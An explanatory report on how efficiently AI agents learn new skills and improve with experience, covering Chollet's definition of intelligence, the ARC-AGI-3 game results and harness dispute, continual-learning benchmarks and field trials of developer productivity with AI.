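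An employer cares how many examples of its own work the system needs after general training. Suppose a clerk learns from two late payments how to get a certain kind of customer to pay, and a model needs 100 times as many. A firm with four such cases a year would need 50 years to supply them. If a thousand such firms let the developer train on their records, they would supply all 200 cases in under three weeks. And if the clerk can explain what she did in a sentence, the model can read that instead of learning from 200 cases.

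Poor sample efficiency therefore protects a fairly narrow kind of work from automation, where the lessons are specific to one employer, come up rarely and are hard to explain. Patel thinks many jobs, including programming, involve a lot of this work. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026, though largely because he expects AI to make their work more valuable.

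## Intelligence as efficient skill learning, and the ARC-AGI-3 results

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed an influential definition of intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that skill alone is weak evidence of a machine's intelligence, since developers can give it as much skill as they like through training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, because nobody is born knowing the game, but a chess program's skill may only show that its programmers were good at learning. Under Chollet's definition, a language model that does a clerk's work as well as she does would still be less intelligent than she is if it had to read a few hundred thousand times as many words to learn it.

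Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. In simplified form:

$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

The full version also weights each task by how much we care about it. The four terms mean the following:

- **Skill** is how well the learner handles new cases after it has learned.
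- **Generalisation difficulty** is how much the new cases demand beyond what practice demanded, from 0 to 1. If every invoice a clerk practises on carries 20% sales tax, "add 20%" is the simplest rule that gets them all right. If the real invoices are the same, the difficulty is 0. If some customers are exempt, it is higher.
- **Priors** are the share of a good solution that the learner had before it started. Irrelevant knowledge adds nothing.
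- **Experience** is the relevant, new information the learner receives along the way. If a fast learner absorbs everything useful in the first ten steps of a hundred-step course, only those ten count. A learner who needs all hundred gets charged for all hundred.

Suppose Ana and Ben both learn to settle disputed invoices, each reaching 90% accuracy on new disputes, and the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. Ana came from a bakery with little relevant knowledge (priors of 0.1) and learned the rest from a couple of dozen cases (experience of 0.2). Ben had done similar work for years (priors of 0.3) but still needed many more cases than Ana (experience of 0.6). Ana scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.2) = 1.5, and Ben scores 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.3 + 0.6) = 0.5. They would get the same mark on an exam, but by this measure Ana is three times as intelligent as Ben.

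Their employer may not care about this difference. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure if the only aim is to do the task as specified. But Ana becomes the better choice when the disputes change.

In practice nobody can calculate these terms exactly, because Chollet defines them using the shortest program that would do the task, and no general method can find that program. He therefore recommends comparing only learners with similar priors. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 commentary, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that.

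### Two readings of a frozen model

Chollet's formal scheme divides a learner into an "intelligent system", which does the learning, and the "skill program" it produces, which he describes as a frozen version of what the system can do at a given task. In one of his examples, the intelligent system is an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games, and the skill program is the finished network. By analogy, the models behind Claude and ChatGPT are skill programs, so any intelligence belongs to the training process, and the frozen models have only skill.

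The same paper also supports a more generous reading. Chollet warns that testing a fixed skill program is only a way to measure skill at one moment, and that a real-world test involves the whole system, which keeps adapting. His definition requires an intelligent system to update an internal state in response to feedback, but that state need not be a network's weights. It could be a context window that fills up with attempts, results and notes. On this reading, the weights are the model's priors, and it learns in context. The model can then be intelligent, but doing ordinary office work well is poor evidence of its intelligence, because it starts with so much relevant knowledge.

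The second reading fits the question about jobs better, because an employer gets the whole system. Chollet seems to have moved towards it. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he contrasted static models with "test-time adaptation", in which a model changes its own state to deal with an unfamiliar problem. He counted some forms of step-by-step reasoning as test-time adaptation.

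Neither reading requires a good memory. To keep the mathematics simple, Chollet assumed the learner starts each task with a blank state, though he noted that one could extend the scheme to lifelong learning. A system could therefore get an excellent score while forgetting everything it learned as soon as each task ended.

### Games without instructions

A test of this kind of intelligence needs tasks that nobody could have prepared for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has had trouble creating tests that stay unfamiliar to models. Its first two benchmarks used puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. When the foundation gave such grids to Google's Gemini 3 as plain numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, matching the benchmark's colour codes even though the prompt hadn't mentioned them.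 The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles.

The third benchmark, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games rely on basic ideas such as objects, gravity, symmetry and pursuit, and avoid words, digits and conventions such as green for "go". In later levels, the player must combine what they learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, and the foundation uses 55 of the private games to test commercial models.

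The score depends on how many actions the AI takes compared with a person:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2$$

If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI gets 1%, and if it needs 20, it gets 25%. Later levels count for more, and the foundation caps the credit for using fewer actions than people do. The score uses actions as a proxy for experience in Chollet's formula. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so a model can rehearse a hundred moves in its reasoning before it makes one.

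Counting completed levels would have rewarded brute force. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) described a program that methodically mapped the states of six preview games and solved a median of 30 of their 52 levels without learning anything.

To set the human baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to play the games in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. When the foundation calls the games fully solvable by humans, it means that some people solved each one, not that most did. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. The "median person" in the foundation's comparisons is also the median only of those who succeeded, so the standard is a little tougher than the term suggests.

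### From under 1% to 100%

The table combines scores from the foundation's launch paper, its September article *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and ARC Prize's *Results* page. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The provider adapter uses the memory features the model's developer built for it.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
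| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| October 13 | Gemini 4 Argon | Not stated | 97.5% |
| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.1% |
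| November 17 | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.0% |

The results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the adapter's score, so the later near-perfect scores probably come from similar set-ups. Either way, models from three companies had nearly solved the benchmark within eight months of its launch, though many smaller models had not. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78% on the second benchmark's static puzzles in October but only 6% on the games.

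In an adapter run at maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than AI, because it thought a model that could solve a game would still need far more exploration. Instead, once a frontier model understood how a game worked, it generally used about as many actions as a person.

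Astra did this without any change to its weights. As it played, it invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", to record rules and unfinished plans. In another set-up, where it could also write and run code, Astra played a maze game with guards. It wrote programs first for finding its way around, then for combat, then for moving patrols, and used another script to check its predictions against what happened. The clerk did much the same when she worked out why the hospital paid late. The human players couldn't write and run code, so ARC Prize doesn't treat this set-up as a fair comparison with people.

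This is strong evidence against the view that a frozen model can't learn anything really new. Greenblatt's point about sample efficiency also looks weaker, at least where feedback is immediate and the rules stay fixed. Astra learned from fewer interactions than people did, regardless of how much text it had been trained on beforehand.

### The dispute over harnesses

OpenAI's launch article, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed the 99.9% score beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that these were different tests, since Sol had used the standard harness. Astra is still far ahead when both models use the standard harness, with 62.7% against 7.8%. It is also far ahead when the comparison uses the adapter, with which OpenAI estimated Sol would have scored around 30%, according to a quotation posted by the forum user intenex.

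ARC Prize originally banned special harnesses from its official leaderboard, with good reason. Researchers built harnesses with a few public games in mind, and one raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The high score partly reflected the designers' insight into particular games, which they had built into the harness. Hendrycks and colleagues banned external tools from their memory tests for a similar reason.

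OpenAI's adapter, by contrast, contains no advice about the games. According to OpenAI, it changes two settings to match real-world use and doesn't target the benchmark. The adapter keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacts the history when it grows long. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best score without the adapter.

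The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player doesn't lose her train of thought after every move and have to recover it from notes. The adapter also uses documented features that any developer can call, so its score is closer to what a customer would get. TNW is right that a model and its harness form an assembled system, but on the second reading of Chollet's definition we should judge that system. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores.

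The standard score should worry people who think notes are enough for on-the-job learning. Astra, the strongest model ARC Prize had tested, lost more than a third of the available marks when it had to rely on its own notes. Successful human players typically finished these games in about eight minutes. A model that leaves something important out of its notes over eight minutes will probably leave out more over six months, although a real agent can also search its old records.

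The adapter run also cost less than the other run, at $18,817 (about $340 for each of the 55 games) compared with $26,098. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game, plus $5 for each one they solved.

### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

At a press briefing on September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the AGI era, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). ARC Prize called Astra a step change in frontier capability but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI-3 games cover a narrow range of skills. Their rules never change at random, and each has a definite goal. ARC Prize had already said at launch that solving the benchmark would not prove AGI.

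In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, took a similar position. He was impressed that Astra built explicit models of the games, but thought the key unknown was how robust this ability is, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. In *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, Buntz (2026) contrasted the result with a study in which earlier AI agents spent six days each on research projects. The agents could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments. Researchers have to decide whether a hypothesis is worth another day without the kind of confirmation a player gets on completing a level.

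Astra may also have trained on similar games. The foundation argued in its launch paper that AI reasoning works only in fields where the model has plenty of knowledge and training has provided exact feedback. If OpenAI had generated thousands of practice games, Astra's success would fit that argument, and in Chollet's formula its priors would be high and the generalisation difficulty low. OpenAI has said that its harness didn't target the benchmark, but its training still might have. Such practice could help only so much on the private games, because the foundation designed them to differ from the public ones. If Astra had no such practice, the foundation's argument is wrong or out of date.

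For the argument about jobs, the largest gap in ARC-AGI-3 is that it doesn't test learning over long periods. A game lasts minutes, and the next one shares none of its rules. Huxiu points out that Astra discards the notation it invents for a game and builds nothing up from one task to the next. The Decoder describes Chollet's own proposal for AGI as a system that adds each useful abstraction to a permanent library and draws on it for later problems. ARC Prize could test for that by giving a player the same game again after three months with one rule changed. A person would probably remember some of the game and have to unlearn the old rule, while a frozen model would have only what its harness had saved.

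### Chollet's forecasts

In February 2026, shortly before the launch, Chollet wrote that he expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year. He warned that scores would rise quickly if the large labs targeted it directly, as he thought they had done with the second benchmark. According to a magazine interview quoted in the forum thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, he called this practice "preemptive brute forcing" because the labs tried to guess every possible task in advance.

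Astra took about six months. Chollet responded that progress had been about twice as fast as he expected and that the new models would challenge views people had formed from earlier ones. A user in the same thread as intenex reproduced his statement. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that he also brought forward his forecast for AGI.

An error of six months on a single benchmark is modest, and Chollet's warning about targeting could explain part of it. His change of mind is more significant because he designed the games to expose what language models lacked, and had argued for years that making models bigger would not by itself produce flexible intelligence. Reasoning models do more than add size, so Astra doesn't refute that claim. But it reached human efficiency at learning new rules sooner than he had predicted, and without the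 permanent library he had proposed.

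## Experiments on whether AI agents improve with practice

An agent that gets 70% of its invoices right may not have learned anything, because it may have been just as good on its first morning. A score that rises over a month doesn't prove learning either, since the later invoices may have been easier, and a flat score could hide learning if they were harder. To control for difficulty, researchers can wipe the agent's memory, give it the same invoices again, and compare the scores.

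The learning gain is a system's score with accumulated experience minus its score on the same tasks without it. Suppose an agent gets 60% of invoices right with its memory wiped and 70% with a month of notes. Its learning gain is 10 points. A weaker agent that goes from 20% to 36% has a gain of 16 points, but it also had more mistakes to get rid of. To allow for this, researchers can divide the gain by the room left above the memoryless score:

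$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

The first agent's normalised gain is 10/40, or 25%, and the weaker agent's is 16/80, or 20%. The measure becomes erratic near the top of the scale. An agent that falls from 95% to 90% has a normalised gain of minus 100%, although its performance has hardly changed.

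### Ten games of Earthborne Rangers

In the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, a player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives by playing cards. The research group Epoch AI built a benchmark, EBR-bench, around it because few people have written about the game, it needs little spatial reasoning, and mastering it can take dozens of playthroughs. Agents played the opening part of the game up to 30 times. They could take notes, and they knew that only the last fifth of their playthroughs would count. Epoch AI's launch report, *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), found in July that the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat, far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that one experienced human had completed. These models outscored those from a year earlier only because they started higher.

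GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had plenty of room to improve at the game. Fatigue from the wilderness removes cards from the top of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round and so gets about 15 rounds a day, while a player choosing at random loses 3.5 and gets about five. The two models lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, because they pursued objectives without first dealing with the animals and obstacles in their way.

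The agents also experimented very little. Players build a deck before each playthrough, and the best deck may be able to score twice as much as the worst. A bad deck carried no penalty in the practice games, yet every model used its favourite type of deck in at least half of them. Gemini rushed through its last four practice games to get to the ones that counted.

Forgetting was only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models a guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of, they completed just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with a recommended deck and step-by-step instructions helped more, which suggests that the models had trouble turning general advice into good moves.

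The launch report compared the models with a single human and had no memoryless comparison. Both changed over the summer, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, which documents the benchmark. The benchmark now measures the learning gain by comparing agents that play ten times with agents that play only twice. Each agent's score is the better of its last two playthroughs, so luck helps both groups equally. An agent can still learn something between its first and second playthroughs, so the method slightly understates the gain.

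For the human baseline, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through the benchmark creators' contacts and paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out. The best human score was 21 out of 21 objectives. Because the researchers couldn't reset the players' memories, they measured each person's improvement from the first two games to the last two scored games. This could exaggerate human learning because players knew their early games didn't count, although they tried hard from the start, according to the game records.

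Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, admired the game but thought the set-up limited the agents' performance. The agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. That choice is reasonable, although an employer would tell the agent to reorganise its notes.

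In September, scores jumped suddenly because OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had worked out how to use one card to avoid most of the fatigue and slow travel. The best human player used the same trick, and earlier models had played the card but had not used it this way. Epoch AI banned the card after checking that the ban made no significant difference to the scores of several other leading models. The ban makes the score a better measure of all-round skill at the game. But finding a shortcut that others have missed is also among the most valuable things a worker can do, and a benchmark that removes shortcuts will only partly measure that ability.

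At the time of the audit, the models' learning gains were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed 2 to 3 more. The Opus 5.5 figure comes from one experimental setting, and Epoch AI had cut its larger experiments to five runs by then, so luck may account for some of it. Still, the claim in the launch report's title was out of date within about three months. More capable models also took better notes, which fits the idea that agents mainly needed to get better at using the memory they already had.

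### Twelve hours on one task

Agents playing *Earthborne Rangers* start the same game over each time. In *EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's research group Seed, agents work on a single task for at least 12 hours. The 134 tasks include optimising production software, writing long machine-checked proofs and preparing financial documents, and they take human experts 57 hours on average. An agent can test its work any number of times. It can also submit versions to a hidden judge, which returns a score or a diagnosis.

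In one task, an agent running GPT-5.5 had to reproduce a published analysis of gravitational waves. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 out of 100 over 224 submissions, though only 27 of them raised it by at least a tenth of a point. The biggest jump came after feedback on the separate parts of the analysis showed that one of them, the motion of the objects producing the waves, was holding down the total.

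Progress on single tasks is jagged like this, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks, however, each model's best score so far follows a smooth curve:

$$S(t) = \frac{S_{\max}}{1 + (t_{\text{mid}}/t)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time spent, $S_{\max}$ is the score the curve levels off towards, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is the time needed to reach half that score, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the score rises. If $S_{\max}$ is 60 points, $t_{\text{mid}}$ is one hour and $\beta$ is 1, the agent has 30 points after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 53 after eight. Each doubling of the time adds less than the one before. Opus 4.8's average scores followed a similar pattern, at 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

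The fitted curve accounts for 99.8% of the variation. Curves fitted to the first six and a half hours also predicted the rest with a typical error of less than a point. But a best-so-far score can only rise and must level off below 100, so many S-shaped curves would fit. The researchers tried three others, which had typical errors of about 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for this one. They derived their formula from a model in which each solved part of a task helps unlock neighbouring parts, and they acknowledge that it can fail when a bottleneck blocks everything else. An employer couldn't use the formula to predict when an agent will master a particular job.

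A rising best score doesn't prove that an agent is learning, because repeated attempts will sometimes succeed by luck. *EdgeBench* tested for this by giving Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six two-hour attempts with everything wiped in between. The continuous run averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. The 6.9-point gain is about 11% of the possible improvement over the separate attempts. Some of it may come from uninterrupted working time rather than from learning, since a four-hour job can't be finished in a two-hour attempt.

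*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed has doubled about every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored similarly low, about 7 points on average, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A larger share of the newer models' submissions were improvements, so the larger gains didn't come only from submitting more often.

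This part of the study had no memoryless comparison, though. A better programmer will fix more bugs in two hours even if fixing the first doesn't help with the second, so this "learning speed" includes a good deal of ordinary skill. The trend also depends on the top two models at each date, and it can't continue for long on a scale that ends at 100.

### A database that changes halfway through

Office tasks usually differ but have something in common, such as a customer or a filing system. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) contains sequences of tasks related in this way from six fields: programming, radio monitoring, clinical studies, database queries, poker and sales forecasting. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that a model can't have learned from its training, such as a poker opponent's bad habits. Two or three experts in the relevant field checked that each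 sequence was realistic and that experience ought to help.

In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews on Amazon. The database is confusing in the way real ones are. One table is named "g2_reviews", a column called "vrf" records whether a review is verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other products. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries for each question, and its reward is the fraction it doesn't use. If it needs 12 queries for the first question, its reward is 0.2. If it has learned the database by the tenth question and needs only three queries, its reward is 0.8.

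Halfway through, a migration renames tables and changes the format of some columns. The agent then has to notice that some of its knowledge is wrong and replace that part while keeping the rest. Agents often failed to do this. They settled on a mistaken idea early and kept it even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

The best system kept its whole history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context window. Its normalised gain across the six fields was 25.4%, compared with 18.2% when the same model used a notepad. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost about $63 a run, over three times as much as giving that model its full history. Asawa and colleagues concluded that plain in-context learning outperforms dedicated memory systems.

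That conclusion is weaker than the headline figure suggests. With GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 had a normalised gain of 20.2%, almost the same as the 20.1% for plain in-context learning. On Snorkel AI's current *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, Mem0 leads by 22.4% to 18.9%. Claude Code, which compacts its history, is level with the best plain in-context system at 24.1%. The longest sequence has only 120 problems, so keeping everything in the context window is much easier than it would be over a year of work. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still had its original 12 systems, none using a model newer than Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.4, so it can't show whether agents have improved on this benchmark as they did at *Earthborne Rangers*.

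The average also combines very different results. Claude Code achieved 65% of the possible gain in sales forecasting and 44% in the database sequence. In the clinical studies, no system found the hidden pattern, and spurious correlations seemed to mislead them. In radio monitoring, the agent has to list every transmitter in a band, including silent ones. An agent without memory can't know about the silent ones, so much of the gain comes from remembering transmitters it has already seen, which takes little skill.

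To find out what knowledge agents kept when a database changed, Asawa and colleagues looked separately at the first problem after each change and at the problems that followed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept the most useful knowledge across changes, though it was slower to take in new details. GPT-5.4 with its full history had almost no advantage immediately after a change, and nearly all its gains came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. A full record was therefore better for learning one version of a database, but a notepad may prepare an agent better for the next version. This matters for jobs because most firms' databases will change at some point.

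### What helps with the next task

Experience can help only if earlier tasks contain something useful for later ones, and many tests don't ensure that they do. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary sequences of tasks with sequences designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures could be reused. Memory systems differed clearly in how well they picked up new knowledge on the designed sequences. On the ordinary ones, the systems looked much alike, gains were often small, and memory sometimes made agents worse. *ContinualSkillBench*, which has 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, found that working through them in sequence generally helped, but the size of the gain varied widely by model and field.

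Practice on related problems may mostly make agents faster. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents short series of machine-learning problems, with half an hour for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from one problem to the next, while another started fresh every time. The experienced copies were ahead by an average of 24 points out of 100 after a quarter of the time, but by only 1.2 points at the end. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished with clearly better solutions when it had experience, while the more capable Opus 5 finished with slightly worse ones.

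An employer would still want this kind of learning, which is what factory learning curves usually measure. But people also learn to do better work, and the agents showed little sign of that. Some relied too much on old lessons, and in one case Sonnet 4.6 stuck with a weaker type of model because its notes were so specific. In a separate test on one series, Qin and colleagues gave fresh agents notes from either earlier problems in that series or an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the irrelevant notes improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones. Perhaps the notes mostly reminded the agents of good working habits, which would help with any problem.

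*Learning on the Job* offers more encouraging but narrower evidence. In its experiments, a frozen model looked up rules drawn from its past attempts. The agent dealt with 97 simulated requests from bank customers, four times each, and could always search about 700 policy documents. After each attempt, it was told whether it had succeeded. In one version, it was also shown the correct sequence of actions if it had failed. It then wrote a rule for next time. Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without these rules, 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also received corrections. Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested only with corrections, went from 24.8% to 39.7%.

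Which model learned more depends on the measure. Mistral's success rate rose 2.6-fold and Sonnet's 1.6-fold, but Sonnet had the larger normalised gain, 20% against Mistral's 11%.

An agent that has seen the correct actions might repeat them when it gets the same request again. The researchers, who work for the company that makes the memory system, reply that the simulated customer talks differently each time and that the rules also helped a model that hadn't written them. Sonnet's success rate rose to 31.4% when it used rules written by the much weaker Mistral. This improvement is good evidence that the rules contained real knowledge about banking tasks.

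The rules helped the agent with problems that had come up before, but apparently not with new ones. Towards the end of the first round, it already had rules from most of the other requests, yet it did about as well on new requests as an agent with no memory. The researchers suggest that this is because the requests had little in common, which Shu and colleagues' results make plausible. The agent might still be useful to a bank, since many bank customers have the same problems. But real feedback is often wrong or late, and the agent in the experiment always received correct verdicts and corrections promptly.

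### Five assignments in one job

The tasks in *Continual Learning Exam* most resemble a job. Each of its 120 series has five assignments for someone in a particular role. In one series, an engineer is responsible for an old processor design. She first compares it with the latest version and lists the bug fixes that matter, then uses that list to explain a faulty counter. Later she adapts the fixes, prepares the processor for a security review, and drafts notices for customers who bought earlier chips. The agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. To pass, it must satisfy every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average.

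Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, completing all five assignments in 28 of the 120 series when it received feedback and could resubmit failed work once. Across 17 combinations of model and harness, feedback and a second attempt raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. An agent that is allowed to correct its work will do better even if it forgets everything the next day, so this increase isn't a learning gain. *Continual Learning Exam* notes that measuring what agents retain would require a matching run in which each agent loses its accumulated knowledge before every series. It reports no such run, so its scores measure how well agents do connected work but not how much experience helped.

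### Why the results disagree

The experiments measure several kinds of improvement, and the table shows how much the comparison matters.

| What the agent practised | Comparison without experience | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same board game, ten times | Two games instead of ten | 5 more objectives out of 21 for Opus 5.5, 2–3 for other frontier models |
| One long task for 12 hours | Six separate two-hour attempts | 6.9 points out of 100 for Opus 4.8 |
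| The same 97 bank requests, four times | No memory between attempts | 10.6 points for Mistral Large and 14.9 for Sonnet 5, with corrections |
| Related problems in six fields, some with changes midway | A fresh start on every problem | At best 25.4% of the available room |
| Related machine-learning problems | A fresh start on every problem | 24 points early on, 1.2 at the deadline |
| Five linked assignments in one role | None | No learning gain measured |

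Agents tend to improve more easily when each task closely resembles the last. In *LifeMem* (2026), a GPT-4o-mini agent with a memory of past experience scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped together, but 39.6 when the same tasks came in random order. Waiting until five new experiences of the same kind had accumulated, then storing them together, recovered 45% of the difference. A clerk's tasks arrive in a more random order, so benchmarks that group similar tasks may overstate how well agents would do in such a job unless the harness also groups experiences by kind.

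In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that storing experience outside the weights doesn't avoid the conflict between keeping old knowledge and taking in new, because old and new experiences compete for space in the context window. An agent may have stored the right lesson but retrieve an outdated one. This could explain why memory helps in one experiment and hurts in another, even if both systems store everything perfectly.

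The models' release dates also matter. *Continual Learning Bench* has results only for models from spring 2026 or earlier, while the gains at *Earthborne Rangers* appeared with models released later that year. But more capable models don't always gain more from experience. Opus 5 did so well from a fresh start on the machine-learning problems that it had less room to improve with experience, even though a person would probably consider it the better learner.

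### How much a poor harness hides

An agent can't use experience that its harness, the software around the model, has thrown away, so some disappointing results may reflect the harness. In *Continual Learning Exam*, six models passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in the Hermes-Agent harness but 16.8% in OpenClaw, with the same feedback and a second attempt in both. This gap is twice the median improvement from the feedback and second attempt.

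Settings within a harness can matter almost as much. When Epoch AI made agents compact their history at 250,000 tokens instead of near the limit of the context window, GPT-5.5 completed nearly three more objectives, while Claude Fable 5 completed two and a half fewer. These effects are about as large as most of the learning gains in October. In *EdgeBench*, a context window of a million tokens instead of 200,000 raised Opus 4.8's score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. The agent could keep files and notes in both cases, so these apparently did not fully replace having the history in context.

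A better harness doesn't necessarily produce a larger learning gain, because it can also raise the memoryless score. There is also evidence that the harness wasn't the main problem in *Earthborne Rangers*. In the July experiments, Epoch AI tried Claude Code, Codex and letting the models run code, but saw no significant improvement. Giving the models an expert's advice improved their play only modestly. Later models then showed gains, even though Epoch AI had turned down most of the auditors' suggestions for making the task easier for the agents. Better harnesses would probably have revealed somewhat more learning in mid-2026, but the models also had to get better at deciding what to try and what to write down.

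## What AI agents in real workplaces show

Employers rarely measure how much an agent improves by learning on the job. By the time an agent has worked somewhere for six months, the staff have also learned how to use it, and its developer has probably released a new model. Field evidence therefore seldom separates the agent's learning from these other changes, but it does show where agents fail at real work and whether those failures look like ones that more experience on the job would fix.

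### Experienced developers in their own code

The study that Patel cited to Amodei, in which developers felt faster with AI but worked more slowly, was *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In it, 16 developers did 246 tasks in well-known open-source projects they regularly contributed to, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

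Developers' familiarity with their projects may explain this. A developer who knows a project well can go straight to the code that needs changing, and knows which sensible-looking fix the other maintainers would reject. The AI started every task without that knowledge, so the developer had to supply it or correct the AI's work. An earlier trial at Google fits this explanation. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found that 96 engineers were about 21% faster with AI on one complex task set by the researchers, where knowing one's own project presumably helped less. But the two trials used different tools, and the Google estimate was imprecise.

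METR's next trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, fits the explanation less well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers, whose projects included smaller and less mature ones, took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. If familiarity were the main obstacle, the second group should have gained more, though the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be chance. The AI still wasn't learning on the job, so something else probably helped the returning developers. Perhaps the models were better, or the developers had learned to use them.

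The true speed-up was probably larger than measured. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Becker and colleagues consider their data only very weak evidence of how much AI helped.

Giving everyone the same task avoids that problem. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. The newer model thus made people about 1.8 times as fast, though both models were frozen and neither had accumulated experience with the script.

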